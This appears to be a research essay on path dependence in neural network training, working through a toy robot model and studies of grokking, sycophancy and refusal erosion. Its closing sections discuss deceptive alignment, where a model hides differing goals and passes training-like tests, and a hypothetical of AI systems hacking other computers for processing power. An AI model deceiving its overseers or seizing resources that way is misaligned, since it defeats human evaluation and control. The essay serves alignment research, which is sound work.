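Both runs learn the training task almost perfectly, but when the station and the door are on opposite sides, one robot moves toward the station and the other toward the door. The behavior was fixed early, but the basin didn't determine it, because both runs are in the same basin.

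*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) proves a general version of this. When gradient descent fits a linear model perfectly to its training data, it ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights, whatever the step size or the order of the examples. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes how training preserves the part of the starting weights that doesn't affect the model's outputs on the training data, which is w₁ − w₂ in the robot's model.

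A small change to the training method can remove this dependence. Suppose following the door needs larger weights than following the station, so weight decay shrinks w₂ by 0.1% at each step and does not affect w₁. Run B still reaches a loss near zero after about ten steps, with weights near (0.2, 0.8). After that, w₂ slowly shrinks, and gradient descent makes up the shortfall by raising both weights equally. The output for (1, −1) passes zero after about 1,000 steps and reaches 0.87 after 5,000, while the training loss stays below 0.00001.

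This is a crude version of grokking, and it happens inside one basin. It proves that Samin's picture is possible, though not that real networks follow it. Run A ends up near the same weights, so the final behavior is settled from the start. But someone who tested run B after 100 steps would see a robot that heads for the door. "Fixed early" can therefore mean that the outcome is already certain or that the half-trained network already behaves that way, and only the first is true here.

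### When the half-trained network misleads

Something similar happens in trained transformers. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave small two-layer networks two labeled handwritten characters and a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. A network could copy the label of the matching character or remember from training which of the two labels was right.

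On ordinary inputs, a network can answer correctly either by copying the label shown in the input or by recalling the label it has memorized. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers built a diagnostic set by swapping the two labels. Early in training, the networks mostly copied the label shown. Later they switched entirely to the memorized label, although the training had not changed. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences and used the same second-layer components. Most of the change was in the first layer. The copying strategy, though temporary, developed faster because the recall strategy was slowly forming alongside it.

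In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The models went through similar phases during training, and three simple properties of a word and its context explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities they gave to words. This suggests weak path dependence on ordinary text, but models could still differ a lot on rare inputs. Das and colleagues cite evidence that language models keep detectable traces of their random seed.

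Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, seems less settled. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked which prompts brought it out in OLMo-3 7B. This pattern kept changing during the main part of pretraining, and the final pretrained model's pattern formed mostly in the last of three stages. In K2-Horizon, another model, the pattern was stable in the middle of training but predicted little about the finished model.

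### Settled under the same training, or resistant to new training?

A behavior that is committed under the planned training may still change if the training changes. Run B, without weight decay, is fully committed to an output of −0.6 for (1, −1), because no order of ordinary buildings can change it. But if the robot then trains on the unusual building (1, −1), the output rises to 0.04 after one example, 0.42 after two, and 0.99 after ten, while its performance in ordinary buildings doesn't change.

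Commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post disagreed over this distinction. One trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The penalty gave the network a different boundary between the two classes, which lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The commenter considered this strong path dependence, even if nearly every ordinary run would end in the same place. Another agreed on the facts but wanted to reserve the term for differences that arise from randomness in training. A fork experiment measures only those differences, so it can't show how much effect an early intervention would have.

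Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested resistance more directly in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained language model with about a billion weights and gave each a different final portion of pretraining data, equal to about 1% of what the model had already seen. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. All six then had identical instruction training, after which they refused harmful requests about equally often and scored within about a point of each other on other tests.

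Next, the researchers trained all the copies on the same preferences for helpful answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. When they instead used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the gap was similar (16.9 points against 6.1), although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well. So two models that behave alike can respond differently to the same further training.

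The order of the data mattered too. In copies that saw both safety text and a second kind of web text, refusals fell by an average of 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 if it came first. This fits poorly with the view that early training matters most. However, the effect almost disappeared when the final portion was only about 0.01% the size of earlier training. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests.

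A network can lose an algorithm even after that algorithm has completely taken over. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), networks that had learned to generalize went back to memorizing when they trained further on a smaller dataset, and their test accuracy often fell to nearly zero. This happens because memorizing a few examples takes smaller weights than the general algorithm does, so weight decay favors memorization. But the networks' earlier training still had an effect. One network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy, while networks that had already generalized kept about that accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

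### From behavior to goals

Even if a behavior is both committed and resistant to new training, the network may not have a fixed goal. The final weights of run A are (0.8, 0.2), so its robot moves toward the station when the station is one step to the right and the door is one step to the left. If the door is four steps to the left instead, the output is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the robot stays still. If the door is five steps to the left, the output is −0.2 and the robot moves toward the door. The robot's response to every layout is fixed, but it doesn't consistently pursue either object.

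Goals also depend on abilities that a network may not have early on. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of AI systems that learn to run a factory and later become capable enough to hack into other computers for more processing power. What they learned from simple factory tasks may not determine what they would do with these new options. Early training could still make some later goals more likely than others, but it might not determine which of two goals the systems develop if both lead to the same actions in the factory.

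Networks can also use most of the same components for different purposes. Singh and colleagues' networks kept the same second-layer components when their strategy changed. A model's ability to plan could similarly form early and stay in place while later training changed what it plans for. This is only an analogy, because those networks labeled characters and had no goals in the sense used here.

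Deceptive alignment is the hardest case because, as Hubinger points out, a deceptively aligned model and a genuinely aligned one behave the same way in training. Any test limited to training-like situations would therefore give them the same score. A fork experiment using such a test could find that behavior was completely fixed even though the copies had different goals.
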